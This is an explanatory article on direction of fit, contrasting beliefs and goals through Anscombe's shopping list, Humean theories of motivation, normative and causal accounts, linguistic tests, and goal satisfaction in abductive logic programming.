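# Goals and Beliefs as Different Kinds of Representation

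## The same sentence as a belief and as a goal

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a fox, a robot, or a program that books train tickets. Most accounts of why agents act rely on two kinds of representation. A belief represents how the world is, and the agent should change the belief if the world turns out to be different. A goal represents how the agent is to make the world, so if the world turns out to be different, the agent should act to change the world. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, trace the modern form of this contrast to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that a desire, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything. The contrast also comes up when logicians ask how to reason with commands and obligations, which do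 not seem to be true or false, and when engineers decide what an artificial agent should store and where.

The best-known illustration comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a short book on what it is to act on purpose. A man walks round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the two lists end up identical and both include "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. Both lists differ from the basket in the same way, but the detective's mistake was to write down the wrong item, while the shopper's was to pick up the wrong one. In the shopper's case, Anscombe writes, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance".

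The two men also correct a mismatch differently. The detective changes his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, while the shopper has to go back for butter. Anscombe remarks that if his wife pointed out that he had bought margarine, he would hardly correct the word on the list. The list bears the same relation to the basket whether he wrote it as an expression of his intention or his wife wrote it as an order. Anscombe limits the comparison to cases where the mismatch is the only thing wrong. A shopping list can itself be bad, say because the household needed eggs and nobody wrote them down, and then a basket that matches the list still lacks eggs.

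### Content and attitude

The two lists share their content, a sentence describing a state of affairs, such as "There is butter in the basket." The detective and the shopper take different attitudes to that content: the detective holds the sentence true, while the shopper aims to make it true. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning whether the representation or the world should change when the two don't match. They have several rival theories of what determines the direction. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, finds the notion already in Anscombe but credits its spread mainly to the American philosopher John Searle, who offered a second illustration, taken from Cinderella. When Cinderella buys shoes, she takes her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, whereas the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot that fits.

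The same distinction appears in speech. In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer compares the utterances "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" Both are about the office door being shut. On the usual view, they express the same proposition (what a sentence states, whatever its wording), which one speaker asserts and the other commands someone to make true. Archer doubts that what they share is a proposition, something true or false, but accepts the usual view for the sake of argument.

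In the office door example, grammar shows whether the sentence expresses a belief or a goal, but in many cases it does not. A passenger stuck in traffic might say "I am going to miss the train", and so might a concert-goer who has decided to stay for the last piece. If asked why, the passenger will mention the blocked road, which is evidence, and the concert-goer will mention the music, which is a reason for acting. Anscombe uses "prediction" for estimates of the future, expressions of intention and orders, and distinguishes intentions from estimates by the kind of justification the speaker would give. She adds that a future-tense expression of intention can be false either because the speaker is lying about what he intends or because he intends it and then does not do it.

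A whole rule can also be either a belief or a goal. *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, a draft book chapter on how agents reason, words one rule for a hungry fox in three ways. The first is about what she needs, the second is an imperative, and the third, which carries the label "Goal", is a plain statement that if she becomes hungry, she has some food and eats it. The fox can use the plain statement in ordinary logical deduction, while the label marks it as something she has to make true. Without the label, the sentence would describe a fox who has food and eats it whenever she becomes hungry. Showing that it is true requires showing that this always happens, whereas the fox can make it true by getting food and eating it each time she becomes hungry. She does not have to make herself hungry first, and she could also make the sentence true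 by never becoming hungry.

### Kinds of goal

"Goal" is the general word for what directs action. Several more specific words cover part of the same ground.

| State | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | A state of wanting something, whether or not the agent acts on it | Wanting a second slice of cake |
| Intention | A goal or plan that the agent has committed itself to carrying out | Having settled on the 8:15 train tomorrow |
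| Achievement goal | A goal to bring about some state once | Get the car repaired |
| Maintenance goal | A standing conditional goal that produces a new achievement goal each time its condition comes true | Whenever the milk runs out, buy more |
| Constraint | A condition that the agent must not break, whatever else it does | Never leave the stove on in an empty house |
| Command | A goal that one party gives to another | "Shut the office door!" |
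| Obligation | Something that a law, rule or promise requires | Return the library book by Friday |

Each example contains a sentence that somebody is meant to make true, or at least wants to be true, and that shouldn't be crossed out just because it is false. The seven names overlap because they describe different aspects of a goal. "Desire" and "intention" describe how the agent holds the goal. "Achievement goal", "maintenance goal" and "constraint" describe what kind of condition has to come true. "Command" and "obligation" describe where the goal came from. The shopper's goal of buying butter fits four of the names at once if his wife told him to buy it (command), he promised to (obligation), he means to (intention), and one packet will finish the job (achievement goal).

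The fox's rule about hunger is a maintenance goal. When she notices that she is hungry, she derives the achievement goal of having food and eating it. She gets the food by praising a crow that has cheese, so that the crow sings and drops the cheese. Eating it achieves that goal, but the rule still applies the next time she is hungry.

A constraint differs from a maintenance goal mainly in its purpose, which is to prevent bad states, and an agent can often respect one by doing nothing. A seat-booking system, for example, may have to keep it true that no two passengers hold the same seat. Computer scientists call such a sentence an integrity constraint, and a database or an agent's record of the world must keep it true through every update. In practice, constraints and maintenance goals differ little. In *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), which describes a design for software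 agents, the integrity constraints include rules that force an agent to react when some condition arises. These constraints have an if-then form, as do the ordinary rules of the agent's program, which the agent uses to work out how to reach its goals. But the constraints are "normative", so whenever the "if" part holds, the agent has to make sure that the "then" part holds too.

Goals also differ in their source. A person's desires are her own, and some of her goals come from her other goals, as the fox's wish for the cheese comes from her rule about hunger. A command comes from someone else. An obligation may come from a law the agent had no part in making, or from a promise she gave freely. The source does not change what counts as success. In the example of the wife's list, the butter has to be in the basket whoever asked for it.

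A more important difference between wanting and intending is commitment. A person can want cake all evening and never reach for it, whereas someone who intends to catch the 8:15 has stopped deliberating and will set an alarm. Searle, as Kissine reports him, adds that the two states are fulfilled differently. If I want a glass of water, any way of getting one will do, even if a stranger hands it to me. But if I intend to raise my arm, the intention itself has to cause the movement, so it doesn't count if somebody hoists my arm with a rope and pulley. Commands and obligations don't require any commitment from the agent. A soldier can hear an order and decide to ignore it, and a borrower can know that a book is due and leave it on the shelf.

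Sobel and Copp point out that people often have conflicting desires and know it, without either desire tending to eliminate the other. An intention is less stable when it conflicts with a desire. In their example, a new desire not to visit Paris has some tendency to eliminate an existing intention to go there. Two intentions that the agent knows she cannot both carry out are a worse conflict, because at least one of the plans will fail. With commands and obligations, the agent may have no say in whether they conflict. Two managers can give opposite orders, and a promise to a friend can fall on the same evening as a shift at work, without the conflict cancelling either duty.

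### Consequence, model, credence and desirability

The two basic sentences "the office door is shut" and "Professor Smith is away" can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. Logicians call each combination a model, meaning an assignment of true or false to every basic sentence, which is different from an AI model. The table lists the four models, with two numbers for a visitor who has come to see Smith and cannot yet see the door.

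| Office door | Professor Smith | Visitor's credence | Desirability for the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Away | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shut | In | 0.1 | 10 |
| Open | Away | 0.1 | 0 |
| Open | In | 0.4 | 10 |

A sentence is a logical consequence of some premises when it is true in every model in which the premises are all true. Suppose the premises are "the office door is shut" and "if the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away". The first rules out both models in which the door is open, and the second rules out the model in which the door is shut and Smith is in. Smith is away in the only remaining model, the top row, so "Professor Smith is away" follows.

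Archer, whose example this is, then replaces the first premise with the command "Shut the office door!" The inference now fails, because a command does not depict the door as shut and is consistent with its being open. Only the if-then premise still rules out any row of the table, and it allows the bottom row, where the door is open and Smith is at his desk. The same goes for states of mind, so content alone does not settle what an agent may infer. Someone who believes the if-then sentence can conclude that Smith is away if they also believe that the door is shut, but not if they merely want it shut.

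Belief and goal, as described so far, are all-or-nothing, but both have graded counterparts. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The visitor's credence in a sentence is the sum of the visitor's credences in the models where that sentence is true. For "Professor Smith is away", that sum is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Desirability is a term from the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It is a number for how welcome the news that a proposition is true would be. The visitor cares only whether Smith is in, so the models with Smith in get 10 and the others 0. The desirability of a less specific piece of news is the average over the models in which it is true, with each model weighted by its credence. For "the office door is open" the calculation is

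(0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 10) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 8,

and for "the office door is shut" it is

(0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 2.

An open door would be good news to the visitor only because it would be a sign that Smith is in. This does not give the visitor a reason to make opening the door a goal, since opening it himself would not bring Smith back.

### Mistaking one for the other

In *Computational Logic, Human Thinking and Action*, the computer scientist Robert Kowalski (2015) gives an agent the task to "make its goals true in the world as seen through its beliefs". The agent uses goals and beliefs together, and treating one as the other can lead it to act wrongly. In an example from *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, a passenger on the London underground has the goal "If there is an emergency then I get help". She believes that smoke means fire,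 that a fire is an emergency, and that she can get help by pressing the alarm button, which alerts the driver. When she sees smoke, she infers that there is an emergency, derives the goal of getting help, and presses the button. If she held the same sentence as a belief instead, she would infer from the emergency that she gets help, so she would see no need to act and would stay in her seat. The opposite mistake often just wastes effort, as when someone who treats "the office door is shut" as a goal walks down the corridor to shut a door that is already shut. But it can also do harm. If the passenger took "there is a fire if there is smoke" as a goal, then on seeing smoke she would try to make sure that there was a fire, and would have to light one if the smoke had some other cause.

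## What makes a state a goal rather than a belief

In the example of the hungry fox, a label marks the sentence about food as a goal, and a designer could attach such a label to any sentence an artificial agent stores. Nobody attaches labels to the states in a person's head, so something else must make one a goal and another a belief. Philosophers have mostly looked for this difference by comparing belief with desire, and many of their theories go back to Hume.

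### Hume and the theory of motivation

Hume claimed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a desire is not a copy of anything. Sobel and Copp call direction of fit the most influential modern version of this claim. In the modern version, a desire can still have a content, such as there being butter in the basket, but it does not record whether the butter is there.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, action needs a desire as well as a belief. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives the example of someone who learns that the building is on fire and immediately wants to call the fire service, warn others and leave. A Humean can accept that the belief leads to action quickly and almost without fail, but holds that it does so only because the person also wants something else, presumably not to burn. Someone without that desire could believe that the building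 was on fire and stay at her desk.

The theory matters for ethics. If the judgement that one ought to help a stranger is a belief, then on the Humean theory a person can make it sincerely and feel no inclination to help. One argument for the theory uses direction of fit, and Law sets it out in four steps:

1. Beliefs, and other states that represent how things are, have to fit the world.
2. With states that motivate action, the world has to fit the state.
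3. No single state can have both directions of fit.
4. So no belief can be a state that motivates action.

Whether step 3 is true depends on what a direction of fit is. Descriptive accounts define it by how beliefs and desires actually behave, and normative accounts define it by how they should behave.

### Smith's causal account

The philosopher Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, gave the best-known descriptive account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to Smith, a belief tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that it is false. A desire tends to last even when the person seems to perceive that what they want is not the case, and it disposes them to bring it about. In Anscombe's example, the detective who looks into the basket and sees margarine stops believing that there is butter in it. The shopper who sees the margarine still wants butter and goes back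 for it.

The same idea applies to very simple machines. The forum post *direction of fit 1* describes a robot that starts a handshake with an expectation and updates it as the handshake goes on. A single parameter sets how far it updates. At a low setting, the robot sticks to its expectation and the handshake is forceful, so the expectation works like a desire. At a high setting, the robot gives way and the handshake is limp, so the same expectation works like a belief. People have no such parameter to read, so Smith's test is how a state reacts to contrary perceptions.

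Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, finds three dispositions in Smith's account: to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, to endure despite that perception, and to make the person act. On this account, beliefs have the first disposition and desires have the other two. No state could be disposed both to disappear and to endure, but a state could be disposed to disappear and also to make the person act for as long as it lasted. So Smith's account would not establish step 3 of the Humean argument even if it described beliefs and desires correctly.

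### Sobel and Copp's dilemma

Smith distinguishes a belief that p from a desire that p by what happens to each when the person comes to be in another state, and Sobel and Copp ask what that other state is. The person must somehow take in the fact that not-p, because a false belief can last for years if the person never notices the facts. But Smith wants to explain what beliefs and desires are, so his explanation cannot rely on the notion of belief. If the other state is or includes a belief that not-p, the account is circular, since it defines beliefs as the states that contrary beliefs eliminate.

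This is why Smith writes of a perception "with the content that" not-p. We would not normally say a driver perceives that the road is wet unless she believes it is wet. But if the road looks wet to her and she thinks this is an illusion, she has a perception with the content that the road is wet without believing that it is.

But a mere appearance often has no effect on belief. On a hot day a dry road seems to have puddles on it, yet an experienced driver who sees this has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. By Smith's test, her state would not count as a belief. An appearance removes a belief only if the person takes the appearance to be accurate, which is itself a belief. So the account either is circular or gives the wrong result.

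Sobel and Copp consider two ways Smith could respond. He could require a perception that counts as evidence against p. But the person herself has to regard it as evidence, and that judgement is a belief too. Or he could let the arriving state be anything with the content that not-p. Then some desires would fail the test, because a person's desire to see Paris tends to disappear once she is quite happy never to have seen it.

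In one of their cases, Fred stays sure that it won't rain even after he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. In another, Nicole is sure that God exists, though she grants that the evil in the world makes it appear otherwise. Both states persist despite a contrary appearance, which counts against their being beliefs by Smith's test. The test would imply that Fred merely wishes for a dry day. No appearance could shake Jim's certainty that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but nobody would conclude that he only wants 2 + 2 to equal 4.

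Sue's case is the reverse. She says that she wants the 49ers, an American football team, to do well, but when they start losing she switches to a team that is winning. Her desire disappears when she sees them losing, as Smith says a belief does when a perception contradicts it, but she was not just predicting that the 49ers would win. Perhaps she really wants to support whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp reply that she can do that only by actually wanting a particular team to win, and that this desire still disappears when the team loses.

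Law adds real cases. Psychiatrists have documented delusional patients whose beliefs resist correction. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women were content with poor health because they knew health care was harder for them to get. If so, their desire for better care faded when they learned they would not receive it.

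### Typical function

Smith suggests that a difficult desire that p may show itself as a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as a prize. This might help with Sue's case, but she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a lottery cannot offer that. If the organisers simply awarded the team a win, she would not have got what she wanted.

A more general reply relies on the word "tends". Sugar is still soluble even when it's in water too saturated to dissolve it. In the same way, Fred's belief might have a disposition to disappear that his stubbornness blocks. Law answers this reply with the Müller-Lyer illusion. A teacher draws two parallel lines on the board, measures them and finds them equal. When he adds small angled lines at their ends, one line looks longer than the other, but he still believes they are equal. Nothing seems to be blocking a disposition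 to disappear here, and there is no reason to suppose that his belief has one.

Smith could instead mean that beliefs usually disappear when a person has a contrary perception, which is probably true. But then some beliefs persist, and something else must make them beliefs. Sobel and Copp are open to the idea that beliefs and desires differ in their typical functions, provided that these include much more than the reaction to a contrary perception, such as their different roles in inference. Frost notes that Smith himself recommends talking about whole patterns of dispositions. This reply seems right, but it makes direction of fit a rough summary of many differences instead of the one difference that explains the rest.

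Frost finds another causal account in the philosopher David Velleman. On this account, a belief is caused by what it represents, while a choice causes what it represents. This fits the detective and the shopper well. But next week's events don't cause our beliefs about next week, and believing that a relationship is failing can help to make it fail.

### Humberstone's second-order intentions

In a 1992 paper, Lloyd Humberstone placed the difference in a further attitude that people take to their own beliefs and desires. It is part of believing something, he proposed, that one intends not to believe it if it is false. It is part of wanting something that one intends it to come about, given that one wants it. In his notation, with B for "believes", W for "wants", ¬ for "not" and the slash for "given that":

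- belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- desire: Intend(p / Wp)

These are second-order intentions, because they concern the person's other states. They would explain why a false belief counts as a failure even when it does no harm, since the believer intended not to have it. They would also cover Fred's case, since he may well intend not to believe anything false even though he is wrong about the weather.

The formula for desire has difficulty with desires that people disown, such as a smoker's craving the day after quitting, because people do not intend to satisfy them. Frost reports that Humberstone accepted that "intend" was too strong here but did not find a better word. The account also uses intention to explain direction of fit, but an intention is itself a state that the world has to fit, so a reader who did not already understand that direction would not learn it from the formulas.

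Humberstone could answer that he was not trying to define belief or desire from scratch. But then his account explains how the two directions of fit are related without explaining what makes a state a goal. It also sets a demanding condition for the hungry fox, who would need intentions about her own beliefs before she could have any beliefs.

### Accounts in terms of what ought to happen

Normative accounts can easily handle Fred's case, since they require only that he ought to give up his belief in light of the evidence, whether or not he does. Mark Platts gave the standard wording in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), though he had doubts about the distinction himself. He wrote that people should discard false beliefs, whereas "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". But many desires should not be satisfied, a problem that the word "crudely" obscures. Frost's example is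 a desire to commit murder out of curiosity.

If the norm for belief is that one should hold a belief only if it is true, the normative account assumes that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied. Sobel and Copp object that direction of fit was supposed to explain this difference.

Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, appeals to norms that relate one mental state to another. A perceptual experience that p makes it rational to believe that p, and a desire that p makes it rational to intend p. Zangwill holds that these norms are part of what perception and desire are. A person can be subject to the norms without obeying them, or even tending to obey them, so widespread irrationality doesn't count against this view.

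Sobel and Copp had already raised their dilemma against an earlier version of this account, asking whether the perceptual experience includes a belief. Because Zangwill's norms can be outweighed, he can say that it does not. In his example, someone who knows that he is hallucinating a dagger still has some reason to believe that there is a dagger in front of him, but has better reason not to believe it. Zangwill must then also say that the driver on the hot road has some reason to think it wet even after years of seeing false puddles, which is hard to accept, though not absurd.

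*Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory, 2012) also uses reasons to distinguish beliefs from desires. On Gregory's account, we have reason to change our beliefs in light of the world, while our desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, which says that a state with the content p is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, the state gives the person a "subjective reason" to make it the case. A subjective reason is a reason from the person's own point of view, so the account does not imply that anyone ought to satisfy a murderous desire. Paar thinks this account would improve theories that define the good as what it is fitting to desire, especially those that start from reasons.

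Gregory argues that his account escapes two of Sobel and Copp's objections. But they also object that any account of this kind gets the order of explanation wrong. Murder is wrong because of what happens in a murder, and it would be odd to say that a killing is a murder because it is wrong. Likewise, they argue, beliefs are subject to norms of evidence because of what beliefs are. Those who think, as Zangwill does, that these norms are part of what beliefs are will reject the comparison, but they must then accept that nothing more basic explains why a particular state is subject to them. Frost adds that anyone who can already tell reasons for belief from reasons for action does not need direction of fit to explain the difference.

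Normative accounts also do little to support the Humean argument. Law imagines offering someone a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If she comes to believe it, she ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and she ought to keep it because of the money. The two "oughts" do not contradict each other, because one concerns evidence and the other her interests. In the same way, a single state could be subject to evidential norms as a belief is and to practical norms as a desire is. So step 3 does not follow from the fact that different norms apply to beliefs and desires.

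### Whether there is one relation with two directions

Frost argues against the idea, suggested by the phrase "direction of fit", that a single relation between mind and world can run either way. Frost first asks what kind of "ought" could apply in both directions. It can't be a moral one, since murderous desires ought not to be satisfied. Nor can it be about what would be good for the person, since a false belief might be good for her and would still be mistaken. The best candidate is a bare standard of correctness, such as the standard that makes some ways of playing a sonata wrong, whatever the player's reasons.

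Every belief is either correct or incorrect, but a goal may not lead to any action that could be either. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be correct or incorrect.

Belief and intention also differ in what they can be about. A person can believe almost anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4, but intentions are normally about what the person will do. A theorist could match the range of belief by counting wishes about any subject as states that the world has to fit, but many of those wishes have nothing to do with action, which the theory was meant to explain.

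Frost traces the mistake to the idea that the world can be at fault. Someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans might say that they ought to fit. If he means this as a criticism of the jeans, he is being petulant, because the jeans cannot do anything about it. Only an agent can meet such a demand, by revising her beliefs or by acting. So in the practical case we assess the agent's action, which is no more outside her mind than her beliefs are.

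Frost reads Anscombe as comparing a belief, which is a state, with a performance, which is an event, rather than comparing two kinds of mental state. On this reading, she compares them because a mistake can occur in either. In her other example, a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. His mistake need not come from a false belief about the buttons. If Frost is right, desire has no place in the example, because someone who wants to press Button A and decides against it has made no mistake.

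Frost's requirement that the relation be perfectly symmetrical is a strong one. A philosopher could drop the symmetry and say that beliefs are judged against the world in one way and goals direct action in a quite different way. This would keep most of what people find convincing in the shopping example, but it would no longer explain why there are exactly two directions of fit.

Another criticism is that the metaphor explains little of philosophical interest, even when clarified. On this view, it captures at most that inquiry and practical reasoning have different ideals, and nobody can state that difference without already relying on the notions of belief and desire. The shopping example would then illustrate two mistakes in inference instead. The detective moves from a particular packet to a wrong general description, while the shopper moves from a general description to the wrong packet.

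### Getting what one wants

All these accounts assume that it is clear when the world fits a desire. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) argues against the usual view that a desire that p is satisfied whenever p is true. Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. If she drank it, "Millie drinks milk" would be true, but it seems odd to say that she would have got what she wanted.

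Some philosophers do not share that intuition, so Grant and Phillips-Brown argue from what Millie is disposed to do. Agents are disposed to satisfy their desires. If Millie had a desire that any milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, which is the only milk she thinks she can get. She is not disposed to drink it, so she has no such desire, even though she wants to drink milk.

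Millie can want milk and also want fresh milk, so she has no need to take back what she said. This answers the objection that she was speaking loosely and only wants fresh milk, since people who speak loosely take it back when challenged. For example, someone who lives just outside Paris and tells strangers that she lives in Paris will admit, if pressed, that she doesn't.

Or perhaps Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her desire not to be sick holds her back. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with a second case. Trina wants somebody to plant a tree behind her house before tonight to hide her neighbour's plastic statue. The only trees she can get are bonsais, and she makes no effort to have one planted. She has nothing against bonsais and would not care either way if somebody offered to plant one for her, so no competing desire is holding her back.

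If Millie believes that there is milk in the refrigerator, her belief is true whether or not the milk is spoiled, but drinking spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire to drink milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown leave open whether her desire has a fuller content than her words express, such as drinking fresh milk, or whether its content does not settle what would satisfy it. On the first option, a goal could still be a sentence to make true, but the sentence would often have to be longer than the one the agent gives. An agent that treated "I drink milk" as its whole goal would count drinking the spoiled milk as a success.

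### A test from grammar

In English, one believes *that it will rain* but wants *it to rain*. The clause after "believe" is finite, meaning its verb has a tense, and the clause after "want" is not. Many other languages also mark a difference. The linguist Friederike Moltmann suggested in a 2024 book that direction of fit might explain the pattern. In *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, Grano (2026) tests this suggestion on a range of English verbs. If it is right, verbs for belief-like states should take "that" clauses, while verbs for desire-like states should take clauses with "for" and "to", as in "Pat wants very much for her son to be a doctor".

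To avoid arguing in a circle, Grano needs a way to determine a verb's direction of fit without looking at the clauses it takes. Moltmann's test uses the word "correct". Calling a belief correct means that what the person believes is true, but it is odd to call a desire correct in that sense. Grano adds a test that uses the phrase "good reason". "Ann has good reason to believe that she will be a doctor" means that she probably will be, but "Ann has good reason to want to be a doctor" cannot mean that.

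| Verb | Takes "that" | Takes "for … to" | Direction of fit on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, assume | Yes | No | Belief-like |
| want, intend | No | Yes | Desire-like |
| hope | Yes | Yes | Both, if "good reason" counts |
| fear | Yes | No | Belief-like, if "good reason" counts |
| pretend, dream | Yes | No | Not belief-like on either test |

The prediction holds for the first two rows. "Hope" fits if hoping is partly like believing and partly like wanting, and some independent evidence supports this. "If you hope to become a doctor, you have to get good grades" is good advice, but the sentence sounds odd if it starts with "If you hope that you will become a doctor". The "if" clause has to state a goal, and the version with "to" does this better. But "hope" and "fear" both fail Moltmann's test, so the prediction depends on the second test.

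"Pretend" and "dream" are harder to classify. Pretending could be analysed as pretending to believe, but the same analysis fails for dreaming, because someone who dreams that they are falling is not dreaming that they believe they are falling. Archer's account instead treats a state as belief-like if it can serve as a premise in an ordinary valid argument. Someone playing Harry Potter at a fantasy convention can reason from "I am Harry Potter" to "Voldemort killed my parents" without believing either. This account also explains why assuming something for the sake of argument is belief-like, even though nobody has to give up an assumption because it is false. But as Grano notes, the argument does not contain the word "pretend", so the example does not show how the verb should behave.

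Even a perfect match would show only that English sorts verbs by direction of fit, and the sorting might have another cause. Grano considers time as one possibility. Wanting and intending are usually about the future, since nobody can change the past, whereas a person can believe, hope or fear that it snowed last night. "Foresee" may be a counterexample, because people foresee only future events, yet the verb takes a "that" clause.

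## Following from premises and being made true

In the example of the office door, once the two premises are true, nobody has to do anything else to make it true that Professor Smith is away. Suppose instead that a caretaker believes only that if the door is shut, then Smith is away, and his goal is that the door be open. His belief rules out one of the four models, and the door is open in two of the remaining three, so his belief doesn't settle whether the door is open. To achieve his goal, he has to bring about a situation that fits one of those two models.

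An agent has nothing to do if its goal already follows from its beliefs, and it cannot achieve a goal that is false in every model of those beliefs. Any other goal is true in some of these models and false in others, and the agent's task is to bring about one in which it is true. Sentences that express goals and beliefs usually have to mention times. If the caretaker can see that the door is shut at noon, any goal he has about the door must concern a later time.

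### Beliefs, goals and candidate assumptions

Abductive logic programming (ALP) gives this task an exact form. The word "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it for reasoning from a conclusion back to an assumption that would yield it. Kowalski and Satoh (2018), in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, use a simple version of ALP to treat obligations as preferred ways of satisfying goals. Their framework is a triple ⟨P, G, A⟩:

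- P contains the agent's beliefs, in the form of a logic program. This is a set of basic facts and if-then rules, and each rule has a single basic sentence as its conclusion.
- G contains the goals, which can be any sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".
- A contains the candidate assumptions, which are basic sentences that the agent may add to P, such as descriptions of actions it could take.

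The task is to find a set D of sentences from A such that every sentence in G is true in the minimal model of P ∪ D. Older versions of ALP separated one-off goals from persistent integrity constraints. Kowalski and Satoh put both into G, so G can contain achievement goals as well as maintenance goals.

One can build the minimal model of a program by starting with the set of its facts, adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. The basic sentences in the final set are true in the model, and all others are false. The model is minimal because any other model of the program with the same vocabulary makes all of these sentences true and some others too.

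In *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, Kowalski (2010) describes a program with one fact, that 0 is even, and one rule, that if a number is even, then so is that number plus 2. In the minimal model, the even numbers are 0, 2, 4 and so on. But the fact and the rule are also true in a model where every number is even. "3 is not even" is therefore true in the minimal model without being a logical consequence of the program. The program only implies that certain numbers are even, and the minimal model adds that no others are.

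Sentences such as "4 is even" and "some number is even" are true in the minimal model exactly when they are true in all models. The answers can differ for sentences that contain "not" or "every", and standing goals nearly always contain "every".

### A fire at time 11

In one of Kowalski and Satoh's examples, P consists of two rules and a fact, along with the usual facts about which numbers are smaller than which:

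- If event E is a fire at time T, then E is a threat at time T.
- If event E is a flood at time T, then E is a threat at time T.
- Event e1 is a fire at time 11.

The first rule applies to the fire, so the minimal model contains "e1 is a fire at time 11" and "e1 is a threat at time 11". It contains no floods and no other threats. The goal is that the agent eliminates every threat at some later time, less than 3 units away:

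∀E, T1 [threat(E, T1) → ∃T2 [eliminate(E, T1, T2) ∧ T1 < T2 < T1 + 3]]

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is some", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The sentence eliminate(E, T1, T2) means that at time T2 the agent eliminates the threat E posed at time T1.

The only threat is e1 at time 11, so the goal requires an elimination of e1 at some whole-number time T2 with 11 < T2 < 14, which is either 12 or 13. The minimal model contains no eliminations, so the goal is false in it. If the agent adds D = {eliminate(e1, 11, 12)}, the new minimal model also contains that sentence, and the goal is true. Adding {eliminate(e1, 11, 13)} instead also makes the goal true, but an elimination at time 14 would be too late. Kowalski and Satoh consider time 12 somewhat better because it is normally better to deal with a problem earlier, but this preference is not part of the goal.

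The agent cannot make the goal true by removing the threat at time 11. Adding sentences to a program of this kind can enlarge its minimal model but never removes anything from it, so e1 remains a threat at time 11 whatever the agent adds. The hungry fox could have satisfied her rule by never becoming hungry, but the agent cannot prevent a fire that has already happened.

But new facts can make the goal false again. If a flood e2 occurs at time 13, the second rule makes it a threat, and the goal is false until the agent adds an elimination of e2 at time 14 or 15. Logical consequence works differently, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. An agent can therefore prove a theorem once and rely on it as long as it keeps the premises, but it has to go on checking a standing goal.

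### Asking, acting and concluding

The sentence about threats can be used in three ways. One is as a query about whether the agent eliminates every threat in time. If only the fire is on record, the answer is no, and nothing more happens. Kowalski and Satoh point out that a query involves no commitment to the truth of the sentence, and someone might ask it just to compile statistics.

As a goal, or integrity constraint, the same sentence has to be true. Kowalski and Satoh use the constraint to generate a further update, the elimination at time 12 or 13, which the agent then has to carry out. Many databases instead enforce a constraint by refusing any update that would break it. That works well for a booking system when a second passenger asks for a taken seat, but refusing to record the fire would leave it burning.

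If the sentence is a belief, the agent concludes that it will eliminate the threat, and so does nothing. The rules in P cannot have "at some time" in their conclusions, so the nearest belief that fits the format is "if E is a threat at time T, then the agent eliminates E at time T + 1". With this rule in P, the minimal model contains eliminate(e1, 11, 12). This is the same model as when the agent had the original P and added the elimination at time 12 as an action. In this model the agent eliminates every threat in time, although nobody has done anything about the fire.

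The model alone therefore does not show whether the agent has dealt with the threat. That depends on whether the elimination was added to the model as an action to carry out or as the conclusion of a rule. In Kowalski's 2010 version of ALP, nothing the agent may assume can also be the conclusion of a rule, which would keep this belief out of P. But he adopts the restriction only to simplify the technicalities and says it is not essential.

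### Constraints as theorems and as truths in a model

In the 1980s, researchers on databases that contain rules as well as facts argued about what it takes to satisfy an integrity constraint. Kowalski describes the main views and gives a small program that satisfies its constraint under some of them but not others. In words, the program's only rule might be "the alarm is on if the alarm is on", and its constraint might be "the alarm is not on".

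| View | The database satisfies a constraint if the constraint … | Verdict on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | does not contradict the database | Satisfied |
| Theoremhood | is true in every model of the database | Not satisfied |
| Epistemic | is a true statement about what the database "knows" | Satisfied |
| Minimal model | is true in the minimal model | Satisfied |

The rule is true whether the alarm is on or off, so the constraint is compatible with the rule but does not follow from it. In the minimal model the alarm is off, because there is no fact from which to derive that it is on.

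The first two views also give odd results for the fire, which looks less contrived than this example, unless we assume that the record is complete. P does not rule out that somebody eliminated the threat at time 12, so the goal is consistent with P, and the consistency view counts it as satisfied before anyone acts. P also does not rule out threats that nobody recorded, so the goal is still not a theorem after the agent has put out the fire, and on the theoremhood view the agent would never succeed.

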